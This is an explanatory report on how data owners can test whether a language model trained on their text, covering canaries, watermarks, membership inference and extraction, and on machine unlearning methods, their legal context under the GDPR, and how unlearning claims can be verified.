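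A random sample is enough for the test, since scoring a billion numbers would take a lot of computation. Say the newspaper drew 730-518-264. It draws 999 other numbers at random and ranks all 1,000 by score. If its own number comes first, the false positive rate for that result is at most 1 in 1,000. If the test instead accepted any place in the top ten, the rate would be at most 1%. To support a claim of one in a million, the newspaper would need to draw 999,999 other numbers, and its own would have to rank first.

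The newspaper has to choose $k$ before seeing the scores, and it needs dated evidence, such as an archived page, to show that it did. If it tests 20 models at 1% each, the chance of at least one false accusation may be as high as 20%, so it should use a stricter threshold for each.

A positive result shows that the model learned from text containing the number, but not where the developer got that text. An aggregator may have copied the number along with the article. The newspaper could give each licensed republisher a different number to tell their copies apart. It could also change its own number on the day it opts out of AI training. If a later model tests positive for the new number, some of its training text dates from after the opt-out, which a test on the articles' wording could not show.

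### Canaries and watermarks in pretraining

The bound limits false accusations but doesn't establish how often the test will detect real use. That depends on whether the model learns the random string, and a string that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace.

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) trained small language models on data after adding the same random string to many of the documents. This kind of *data watermark* marks a whole collection. The owner tests for it by comparing the model's loss on the chosen string with its loss on other random strings. Detection improved as more documents carried the string, but it improved little beyond 200 documents. Longer strings worked better because their average loss varies less by chance. Larger datasets weakened the signal, though it stayed strong if the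 model grew as well.

Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a finished model with 176 billion weights, without inserting anything into its training data. That data already included forum posts containing hashes, which look random and can therefore serve as canaries. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, had less success with a smaller model. They inserted made-up sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-weight model from scratch. Existing tests could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times. Detection reached an AUC of 0.75 for longer sequences repeated many more times.

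The newspaper would do better with a string much longer than nine digits, and with one string shared across its articles instead of a separate one for each. It has enough pages to repeat that string thousands of times. That is well above BLOOM's threshold of 90 occurrences, but the threshold may be higher for models trained on far more text.

A canary added today cannot be used to test an older model. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by extending the idea of ready-made canaries. The researchers look for strings such as hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses in data that is already public. Because they know how software generates each kind, they can produce as many alternatives as they like and check whether the model consistently ranks the real strings higher.

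They tested three Pythia models and one OLMo model, with 2.8 to 12 billion weights, on collections of 100 such strings, generating 127 alternatives for each string. The p-value was below 0.01 for every collection in the training data and above 0.05 in all seven tests on data that was not, so there were no false positives at the 0.01 threshold. Seven tests are too few to establish a low error rate by themselves, but the ranking argument provides a reason to expect one.

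That argument still depends on the alternatives having the right format. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated mismatched alternatives, they got false positives. The strings must also not have spread elsewhere. Other pages may repeat a shortened link from a popular news story, and a model could learn it from them. Ordinary news articles also contain far fewer of these strings than code or technical forums do, so the newspaper may struggle to find 100.

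### Watermarks in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so one owner's text can make up a larger share of them. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) presents a watermark for fine-tuning data that an auditor can detect from generated text, without token probabilities. The owner secretly selects 250 random pairs of common words and has a language model edit the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The auditor later has the suspect model generate thousands of short texts and checks whether the selected pairs appear together unusually often, compared with all the pairs the owner could have selected. Because the selection was random, the false positive rate has a guaranteed limit, as in the rank test.

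Researchers watermarked sets of 1,000 exam questions and used them to fine-tune four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. At a 5% false positive rate, they detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. They then mixed one of the watermarked sets with unmarked text. When the watermarked set made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens, the typical result was still significant for all four models. At 0.7%, it was significant only for the two larger ones.

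Huang and colleagues did not test pretraining, where the newspaper's articles would be a far smaller share of the data. Their method also rewords the text, which an editor might accept in a practice exam but not in a news report.

Some proposals have even less evidence. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports detection rates of up to 78% for hidden phrases and code patterns, but these come from simulated scores, not tests on a trained language model. A developer can also weaken such signals by altering its data before training.

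### Extraction as proof

The newspaper needs neither canaries nor comparison articles if it can get the model to reproduce a long passage of an article. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* relied partly on long snippets of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. Zhang and colleagues explain why such evidence is stronger than a low loss. If an auditor tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts, and the model could plausibly have responded with any of $|\mathcal{U}|$ different texts, the false positive rate is approximately bounded by

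$$\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

For example, suppose each token of a 50-token passage had only two equally plausible choices. There would be $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion, possible passages. An auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would have about one chance in a trillion of getting the newspaper's exact words by luck.

This calculation is idealized because real continuations are not equally likely, but it does explain what makes an extraction convincing. The passage should be long and hard to guess, and the prompt should be short and not contain the answer. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", we learn nothing about its training data. A summary is also weak evidence. Some authors sued OpenAI after ChatGPT summarized their books, but a model could write such a summary from reviews and Wikipedia pages.

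Convincingly extracting a passage of a news article from a model shows that the wording very probably reached the training data, but not which copy the developer used. The wording may have come through an aggregator, and the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that near-copies can be enough for extraction.

Extraction also works for only a small part of most models' training text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well their membership test detected it, so an auditor who fails with one method may still succeed with the other.

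### Why a negative result does not prove exclusion

Suppose the newspaper tests one article and finds nothing. Before the test, it thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had used the article. With the basic test from the OLMo 2 experiment, which catches 3.8% of the documents in the training data at a 1% false positive rate, the chance after a negative result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.962}{0.5 \times 0.962 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 49\%$$

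The newspaper has learned almost nothing from this result, even though the test had an unusually good comparison model. Failing to detect a canary is similarly ambiguous, because Meeus and colleagues could not detect sequences they had inserted 100 times. The same problem arises when researchers use membership scores to judge whether a developer has deleted data from a model.

A negative result is stronger evidence of exclusion when the auditor knows how often the test detects data that was used in training. The auditor can estimate this by including a positive control, such as marked pages that the developer admits to using. If the test detects a string that appears on 500 of those pages but not the newspaper's string, which appears on 5,000 similar ones, the developer's claim that it excluded the newspaper's pages becomes more credible. The result would still not cover copies that other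 sites had made without the string. An owner with only a handful of short texts may never have enough data for such a test.

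## How unlearning works and how much it removes

Data owners who establish that a developer trained a model on their data will often want the data's influence removed. Unlearning tries to do this to the finished model. The *forget set* is the data to be unlearned, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. The standard for judging the result is a *retrained reference*, a model that the developer trains again without the forget set.

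### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person require an organization to erase personal data about them without undue delay. *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, the UK's lightly amended version, lists six grounds for erasure. Three matter most for AI training: the person has withdrawn consent, the person has objected and the organization has no overriding reason to keep using the data, or the organization used the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair.

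The right under Article 17 belongs to the person the data describes, so a newspaper can't use it to get its articles out of a model. Someone named in an article might be able to use it, and so might someone whose address appears in an old forum post.

Nobody disputes that the right to erasure covers personal data in the training files. Whether it also covers the model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), argues that they don't. It reasons that a model splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments and stores only how fragments tend to follow one another, so nothing in the model relates to a particular person. It considers extracting personal data from a model too difficult to change that conclusion. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and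 outputs but not from the model.

The argument looks weaker now that a model has produced nearly all of a Harry Potter book from a short snippet, although a famous novel is far easier to extract than one forum post. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats such models as personal data, which would extend erasure rights to the information inside them.

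The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wants them to decide case by case. In an opinion on AI models, EDPB (2024) said that a developer can't escape the GDPR merely by asserting that its model is anonymous. If the developer used personal data unlawfully, people can request deletion, and an authority can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model.

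France's data protection authority, CNIL, gives the most practical advice. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies the right to any model that isn't anonymous, which in CNIL's view generally includes large language models trained on public sources. What the developer must do depends on how sensitive the data is and how much the remedy costs. In one example, a public figure asks to be removed from a model that correctly describes public figures' activities. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer must offer some solution.

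CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy and lets developers handle several requests in one retraining run. The GDPR normally gives developers one month to respond, which can be extended by two more, so CNIL suggests filtering the outputs until the retrained model is ready. It also recognizes that a developer may not be able to find one person's data in the weights, so the person with the old forum post might have to supply the prompts that make the model output the address.

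The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If sensitive data such as health information appears in a model's output, the draft says the developer should block it immediately and consider unlearning in the longer term. Under the draft, unlearning would be an acceptable alternative to filters or retraining if it could guarantee deletion. CNIL also warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse today. A cheap and reliable unlearning method would therefore remove a developer's best reason for refusing such requests.

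### Exact and certified unlearning

Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so definitions of unlearning compare the range of models that two procedures could produce. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the dataset, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S]$$

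In words, every outcome is as likely after unlearning as after training without the forget set. *Certified* unlearning allows a small, stated difference:

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

The same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the probability of any outcome can change, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. Suppose 1% of retrained models would complete a certain article. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, at most 1.1% of unlearned models could do so. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula gives 148%, which sets no useful limit. The newspaper can't tell how much a developer's claim of certified unlearning guarantees unless the developer gives both numbers.

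Certified methods typically estimate how the forget set changed the weights, reverse that change, and add random noise to hide whatever the estimate missed. Achille and colleagues explain that a rougher estimate takes less computation but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

The mathematics works best for simple models whose prediction error has a single lowest point. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) notes that newer proofs cover neural networks, but the noise can noticeably reduce accuracy as the number of weights grows. This is a serious obstacle for a model with 70 billion weights.

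All other methods are *approximate* unlearning, which comes with test results but no guarantee. Even a perfect guarantee covers only the data listed in the forget set $F$. If $F$ omits the aggregator's copies, a model that exactly matches the retrained reference will still have learned from them.

### Retraining all or part of a model

Full retraining is the simplest exact method. The developer deletes the forget set and runs training again. If it saved checkpoints, it can restart from the last one it saved before training on any of the deleted data. This works well for data used late in training. It wouldn't help the newspaper, because developers usually shuffle their data. With 10,000 articles spread at random through a run, the first would appear, on average, about 0.01% of the way in.

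SISA, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*, limits how much of the model each document can affect. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one submodel on each.
2. Within a shard, it feeds in the data slice by slice and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
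3. To answer a question, it runs all the submodels and combines their predictions.
4. When a deletion request arrives, it finds the affected shard, goes back to the checkpoint before the relevant slice, and retrains that submodel from there.

Suppose training on the full dataset takes a million processor-hours, and the developer uses 20 shards with 10 slices each. Retraining one submodel takes about 50,000 hours. If the submodel sees each slice once and the unwanted document is equally likely to be in any of them, the developer has to repeat 5.5 slices on average, which takes 27,500 hours, or 2.75% of the original total.

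The savings shrink quickly when a request covers many documents. If $m$ documents land in $s$ shards at random, the expected share of shards affected is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^m$$

With 20 shards, the expected share of the model to retrain is 5% for removing one document, 40% for 10 and more than 99% for 100. To remove the newspaper's 10,000 articles, the developer would have to retrain everything. The developer could instead group the data by owner, which would put all of the newspaper's articles in one shard, but the aggregator's copies would probably be in another.

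In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA made unlearning 4.63 times as fast as retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast. Achille and colleagues list the drawbacks of smaller shards: every question has to pass through more submodels, the developer has more to store, and each submodel learns from less data, which can lower accuracy. That last drawback is likely to be severe for language models, because they depend heavily on a huge, varied dataset.

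### Changing the finished weights

Most research on language models looks for something cheaper than retraining. The common methods continue training for a short time with a new objective.

*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards. Instead of shifting the weights to predict a forget-set article better, the developer shifts them to predict it worse. Done alone, this soon damages the whole model, because the article shares its words and grammar with everything else. Developers therefore usually add a *retain term*, which keeps training the model normally on other text:

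$$\min_w \; -L(w, F) + \lambda L(w, R)$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $R$ is a sample of the retain set, and $\lambda$ is the weight on preserving the model's abilities. This combination is called gradient difference.

The first term has no natural stopping point. An article's loss rises from 2.3 when each token has a probability of 1 in 10 to 13.8 at 1 in a million, so the objective keeps rewarding further damage. A model that had never seen the article would still predict much of it correctly from ordinary English. Gradient ascent can easily push the loss past that model's level, and the retain term only protects abilities that its sample covers.

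*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the probability of a forget-set text under the current weights, $p_w(x)$, with its probability under the original weights, $p_0(x)$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_w(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Each NPO update is $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$ times as strong as the corresponding gradient ascent update. At the start $r = 1$, so the two are equally strong. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the model now assigns a 100-token passage a probability $10^{20}$ times lower than it did originally, which means that each token's probability has fallen by about 37% on average. NPO's update is then only 2% as strong as gradient ascent's. This weakening prevents the worst collapses, but it depends on how far the model has moved from its original behavior, not on how a retrained model would behave. SimNPO, a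 variant, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the text.

*Representation editing* works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. The best-known method, RMU, picks a random direction $u$ and trains some of the middle layers to minimize

$$\lVert h_w(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h_w(x_R) - h_0(x_R) \rVert^2$$

where $h_w$ and $h_0$ are the activity at one layer in the new and original models, $x_F$ and $x_R$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first part replaces the normal activity for unwanted text with something meaningless, and the second leaves the activity for other text alone. Most of the weights stay as they were, including those in later layers that turn internal activity into words. The model may therefore answer strangely about the deleted subject, which a model that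 had simply never read about it would not do.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Researchers compare these methods mainly on two benchmarks from 2024. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so a model can only know about them from the benchmark. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget up to 20. MUSE uses BBC News articles and Harry Potter material, and is closer to the newspaper's problem.

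*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tested five methods on TOFU. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one trained without the forgotten authors, and model utility measures its remaining general ability. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
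|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | Not given |

The newer methods forget more and preserve more, but none comes close to the retrained reference. A wider comparison from November, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested eleven methods on the task of forgetting 20 authors. Seven forgot well, but only one of the eleven also preserved the model's performance on the other authors. That method trains the model to prefer a different answer, and an outsider could tell from the answers which authors had been deleted. Achille and colleagues call this the Streisand effect. A model that behaves oddly only when someone mentions the person with the old forum post could draw attention to what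 that person wanted forgotten.

The clearest published figures on MUSE are still the original ones. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on news articles and then had it unlearn some of them. The paper scored how closely the model continued the deleted articles word for word, and how well it answered questions about the deleted and remaining ones, each out of 100.

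| Model | Verbatim recall, deleted articles | Questions, deleted articles | Questions, remaining articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with a retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The reference model, retrained without the deleted articles, shows what successful unlearning would look like. It still scores 20.8 for word-for-word recall because some phrases are easy to guess. Gradient ascent wrecks the model, which then scores zero on everything. Adding a retain term brings answers about the deleted articles close to the reference but halves the score on other articles. After NPO with a retain term, the model almost never repeats the deleted text but answers questions about it nearly as well as before. This is closer to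 suppression than to removal, though a newspaper that worries only about copying might accept it.

Both benchmarks probably make unlearning look easier than it would be in practice, because their models learn the material in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning begins. A deployed model would have learned from the newspaper's articles during pretraining, mixed in with copies, quotations and other outlets' reports of the same events.

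Tiwary and colleagues propose a repair that works on top of any unlearning method. It raises average scores for forgetting and for retained ability from about 0.75 to 0.90 on TOFU. In the finished system, the original model still drafts each answer. The software compares how likely the draft is under the original and unlearned models, and rejects it if the gap suggests that it contains deleted content. This may be a good filter, but it does not remove the data, because the developer must keep running the model that the data owner wanted changed.

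### What stays inside the model

A model can stop giving an answer while still holding the information behind it. Goel and colleagues looked for such leftovers by comparing internal activity before and after unlearning. They trained simple classifiers to read this activity and tell whether a question concerned a forgotten author. Let $Y$ be the correct yes-or-no label, and $B$ and $U$ the activity before and after. The information that each contains about the label splits into two parts:

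$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only }B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only }U} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

Unlearning has removed the part found only in $B$. The shared part has survived, and Goel and colleagues call it *residual knowledge*. To estimate it, they trained one classifier on each model and required the two to agree. The results are in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

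For the same Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference, 0.26 after NPO, 0.14 after SimNPO and 0.08 after RMU. The retrained reference had only 0.002 bits, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting traces of training and not just differences between the two groups of questions. The usual forgetting score can miss these traces. On a Gemma model, NPO and SimNPO both scored 0.73 for forget quality, but NPO left 0.23 bits and SimNPO left 0.13.

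The classifiers detected only whether a question was about a forgotten author, which is much less than recovering the answer. A high figure is good evidence that unlearning failed, but the method gives only a lower bound on residual knowledge, so unlearning may have failed even when the figure is low. Residual knowledge still appears to matter, because models with more of it were more likely to reproduce the forgotten material after further training, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 across three model families. A standard membership test predicted this less well, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51.

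Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested recovery more directly. They had models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so the information must have survived in the weights.

This could happen without anyone trying to undo the unlearning. A company that downloads a model often fine-tunes it for its own purposes, and harmless fine-tuning can bring back some of what the developer suppressed.

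Compression can have the same effect. To run a model on cheaper hardware, developers often round its weights to a small set of values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0329. Both round to 0.03, so compression erases the change. Methods with a retain term are especially vulnerable, because they are designed to change the weights as little as possible. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models unlearned with such methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding to 4 bits per weight raised the average to 83%.

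These experiments show that a developer who tests only the full-size model's answers can't tell the newspaper what a compressed or fine-tuned copy will do. Some unlearning methods may not fail in this way.

### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping each owner's contribution separate from the start. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in July 2025, does this for language models:

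1. The institute trains a shared model on public data.
2. A data owner copies it and trains an additional module on private data. The shared part stays frozen, so the module learns to work alongside it.
3. The owner hands over the finished module without handing over the data.
4. The institute combines the modules into one model. A component called a router decides which of them to use for each token.
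5. If an owner withdraws, the institute deletes that owner's module and the router entry that points to it.

Each owner trains a module against only the shared model, so no module learns from another owner's data. Deleting the newspaper's module therefore leaves the model that would have existed if the newspaper had never joined, provided nobody has trained the combined model further. No one has to estimate the newspaper's influence or retrain anything.

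*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of a model with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' modules improved performance over the shared model by 41% on average, and performance was about 10% better than with earlier ways of merging separately trained models. Removing the module trained on news lowered performance on a news-writing task but had little effect on other tasks. When an owner leaves, the model therefore loses mainly the abilities that the owner's module added.

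With the modules added, the largest version of the model uses 20 billion weights for each token, compared with 7 billion in the shared model alone, so running it takes nearly three times as much computation. The owners also need the skill and hardware to train a module, or a partner they trust with the data.

Withdrawing a module doesn't change the shared model. If the shared model's public data came from a web crawl that included the aggregator's site, the model still contains the newspaper's text after the newspaper's module is removed. A module from another owner who held copies of the text also still contains it. The institute can't recall modules that others have already downloaded, or remove the newspaper's influence from a second model that someone trained on the first one's answers.

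Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose a different way to prepare for deletion requests, intended for personal records. The developer first trains a model on a protected version of the data, for example one in which nobody can match a record to a person with a probability above $1/k$. It saves that model, then fine-tunes a copy on the real data for everyday use. When someone asks to be forgotten, the developer fine-tunes a new copy of the saved model on the real data without that person's record. The person's data then influences the model only through the protected version. They argue that this satisfies the law, because anonymized data is no longer personal data. They tested the method on tables and images with much smaller models. Protecting a person's record is also easier than protecting free text, where a single unusual detail can identify someone.

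### Retrieval stores

A developer can also keep an owner's data out of the weights altogether and let the model look it up when needed. In this arrangement, the text sits in a searchable store. When a user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages and either places them in the model's prompt or uses them to adjust its predictions directly. The second method mixes two probabilities for the next token:

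$$p(\text{token}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{store}}(\text{token}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(\text{token})$$

Deleting an article from the store immediately removes its contribution to the first term, and the weights don't need to change because they never contained the article. CNIL cites such stores as a case where people can exercise their rights in the usual way. It also warns that a user may wrongly blame a model for information that came from a connected store, which another company may control.

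In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on public-domain and openly licensed text, which left it weak on subjects such as news. They then put text with more restrictive terms in a store for the model to search. On predicting unfamiliar kinds of text, the store closed about 90% of the gap between their model and one trained on a broad mix of data. The result doesn't show that a model with a store would reason or write as well as one trained on everything. Searching a large store also slows down each answer.

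A store also helps the newspaper because each entry can carry a web address and a date. The developer can delete all of the newspaper's articles in one step and search the rest for near-copies. An auditor with access to the store can check whether any articles or near-copies remain. While the articles are in the store, though, the model can retrieve their full text and quote them more easily than it could from memory. Deleting them doesn't remove saved answers or summaries, or anything the model learned if a developer later trained it on those answers. And if the weights already contain the articles from an earlier crawl, emptying the store won't remove them.

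### What developers do with requests

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have reported unlearning an individual owner's data in a model it has deployed. According to Kota, privacy teams usually delete a person's source data wherever the company stores it and exclude the person from future training, fine-tuning and feedback, but they don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. Kota defends this as the most honest answer available with current technology, but acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested it. The argument doesn't cover memorized data, so someone who can get a chatbot to print their old address has a much stronger claim than someone who only suspects that the developer used it.

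## Verifying a claim of unlearning

A developer that unlearned the newspaper's 10,000 articles would still have to show that its model now behaves like the retrained reference. Normally no such reference exists, because developers unlearn to avoid the cost of retraining, so an auditor has to judge the developer's claim by an indirect test. Models that still contain the data can pass some common tests, and a model that never learned the data can fail a test that uses a badly chosen comparison.

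### When a score near chance means forgetting

The usual test is membership inference. The auditor scores the deleted articles and a set of articles the model has never seen, then calculates the AUC. An AUC near 0.5 means the score separates the two groups no better than chance, and researchers commonly conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted articles. That conclusion is sound only if the unseen articles score as the deleted ones would after a real deletion.

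In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this assumption on models with a known history. They used two collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (excerpts from books), and two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each of the four combinations, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 texts, 200 of which formed the forget set. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the other 800 texts as a retrained reference for the fine-tuning stage. They ran the whole procedure three times.

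Their membership score is a text's loss in the fine-tuned model divided by its loss in the base model, which corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. The retrained references had never been fine-tuned on the forget set, so their AUC should have been about 0.5:

| Collection | Llama reference | Qwen reference |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

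Gulati and Wunder accept a comparison only if the reference's AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55, so ArxivMIA passes and BookMIA fails. An AUC of 0.122 is as far from chance as 0.878, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other. An auditor who relied on BookMIA would have accused a developer of keeping data that it had left out.

The likely cause is the choice of comparison texts. BookMIA sorts books by whether the base model probably saw them in pretraining. The forget and retain sets came from the "probably seen" books, while the comparison texts came from the others. Fine-tuning on 800 excerpts from one group apparently changed how well the model predicted that whole group, including excerpts it had not trained on. Similarly, in the OLMo 2 experiment, training on some scientific papers made the model assign higher probability to others.

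When Gulati and Wunder compared the forget set with unused excerpts from the same group of books, Qwen's AUC moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this check only after seeing the problem, and only for Qwen, so it doesn't explain the Llama result. The book excerpts were also longer than the abstracts, which may have contributed. Checking the base models before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, because their AUC was about 0.46 on both collections.

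Validating a test this way takes a few retraining runs, but the developer doesn't have to repeat them for every deletion request. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' documents could realistically do these runs. Retraining is much less realistic in the newspaper's case, because its articles went into pretraining. Gulati and Wunder also limit their evidence to fine-tuning.

### Meeting every condition at once

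A ruined model can pass even a valid membership test, because it predicts deleted and unseen articles equally badly. Gulati and Wunder therefore require the same model to meet three conditions:

- Its membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55, on a comparison that the retrained reference has passed.
- Its loss on the forget set has moved at least half as far as retraining would have moved it, while its loss on the retain set has moved by no more than a fifth of that distance.
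- Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, has risen by no more than 10% on retained text and on separate test text.

The second condition uses a ratio. For a set of texts $P$ and a forget set $F$, it is

$$\text{shift}(P) = \frac{L(\text{unlearned}, P) - L(\text{original}, P)}{L(\text{retrained}, F) - L(\text{original}, F)}$$

where $L$ is the average loss. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 on the forget set and the retrained reference has a loss of 2.4. The unlearned model then needs a loss of at least 2.2 on the forget set, and its loss on the retain set may change by at most 0.08.

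Some shift occurs even when nothing is deleted. Fine-tuning again on the same data with different randomness produced a shift of about zero, but a routine update with 200 new texts produced a shift of 0.13 on ArxivMIA and 0.06 on BookMIA. An auditor could therefore mistake a routine update for unlearning if the only evidence was a slight rise in loss on the supposedly deleted texts.

Gulati and Wunder tested gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, NPO with a retain term, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original on retained data and diverge from it on the forget set. They drew their main conclusions from ArxivMIA with Llama, where the membership comparison was valid. In that setup, the retrained reference met every condition in all three runs, but no setting of the three unlearning methods did.

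Gradient ascent shows why the conditions have to apply together. At low strength it changed too little, and at high strength it damaged the model. Four of the seven strengths tested would have passed on membership score alone, with an average AUC within the accepted range, but their perplexity on retained text was between 13 times and 49 million times its original level. On the corrected BookMIA comparison, a strong version scored 0.501, closer to chance than the retrained reference, even though two of that version's three runs had collapsed.

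Averages can also mislead. One setting met the conditions on shift and perplexity on average across its three runs, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. A developer deploys a single model, so an auditor needs to judge that model.

These results cover two small models that the researchers fine-tuned by training a limited set of added weights. The thresholds are practical choices, not statistical limits, and other settings might pass. But using several conditions makes it harder for a developer to select favorable evidence. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, so a developer could report only the tests the model passed. Agreeing on the tests and thresholds before unlearning starts would prevent this.

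### When deleted records are rare

An auditor may also want to know which records a developer deleted, for example to check the developer's list. With the models from before and after the deletion, the auditor can rank records by how much their loss rose. In tests on retrained reference models, this ranking identified the deleted records nearly perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99.

Even a very good ranking can produce mostly false alarms if few records are deleted. Let $\pi$ be the share of records that the developer deleted, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged records that the developer really deleted, called precision, is

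$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose an auditor runs a test with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate on 100 deleted records and 10,000 others. The test correctly flags 90 of the deleted records and wrongly flags 500 of the others, so only 90 of the 590 flags, or about 15%, are correct. To raise precision to 90% without missing more deletions, the auditor would need a false positive rate of 0.1%.

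Gulati and Wunder used their measured error rates to project precision for the same ratio of one to 100. The projected precision of the two best detectors ranged from 37% to 79%, despite the near-perfect AUC.

The same arithmetic applies to a regulator that screens many unlearning claims for a few false ones. If one claim in 101 were false and the test had the error rates in the example, about 85% of the regulator's accusations would be wrong. The regulator could use such a test to decide which developers to investigate, but not as grounds for fines.

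Comparing the two models also creates a privacy risk. If a developer publishes the weights from before and after a deletion, anyone with a list of candidate records can look for the ones whose loss rose most and learn which ones people wanted deleted.

### A signal that the developer trains in

Tiwary and colleagues call a developer's ability to show evidence of deletion *auditability*, and measure it alongside forgetting, retained knowledge and leakage. Leakage here means that an outsider can tell from a model's answers which data it has unlearned. For a response of $n$ tokens, their audit score is

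$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_0(y_i) - \log p_u(y_i)\right]$$

where $p_0$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give each token after reading the question and the earlier tokens. If unlearning lowers every token's probability from 50% to 5%, $G$ is about 2.3. If nothing changes, it is zero. Auditability is the AUC with which $G$ separates the forget set from the retain set.

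None of the eleven methods tested did well on all four measures. Eight were auditable and four fully resisted leakage. These two goals conflict because a large change in the model's predictions is easy for an auditor to measure, but outsiders may also notice it in the model's answers.

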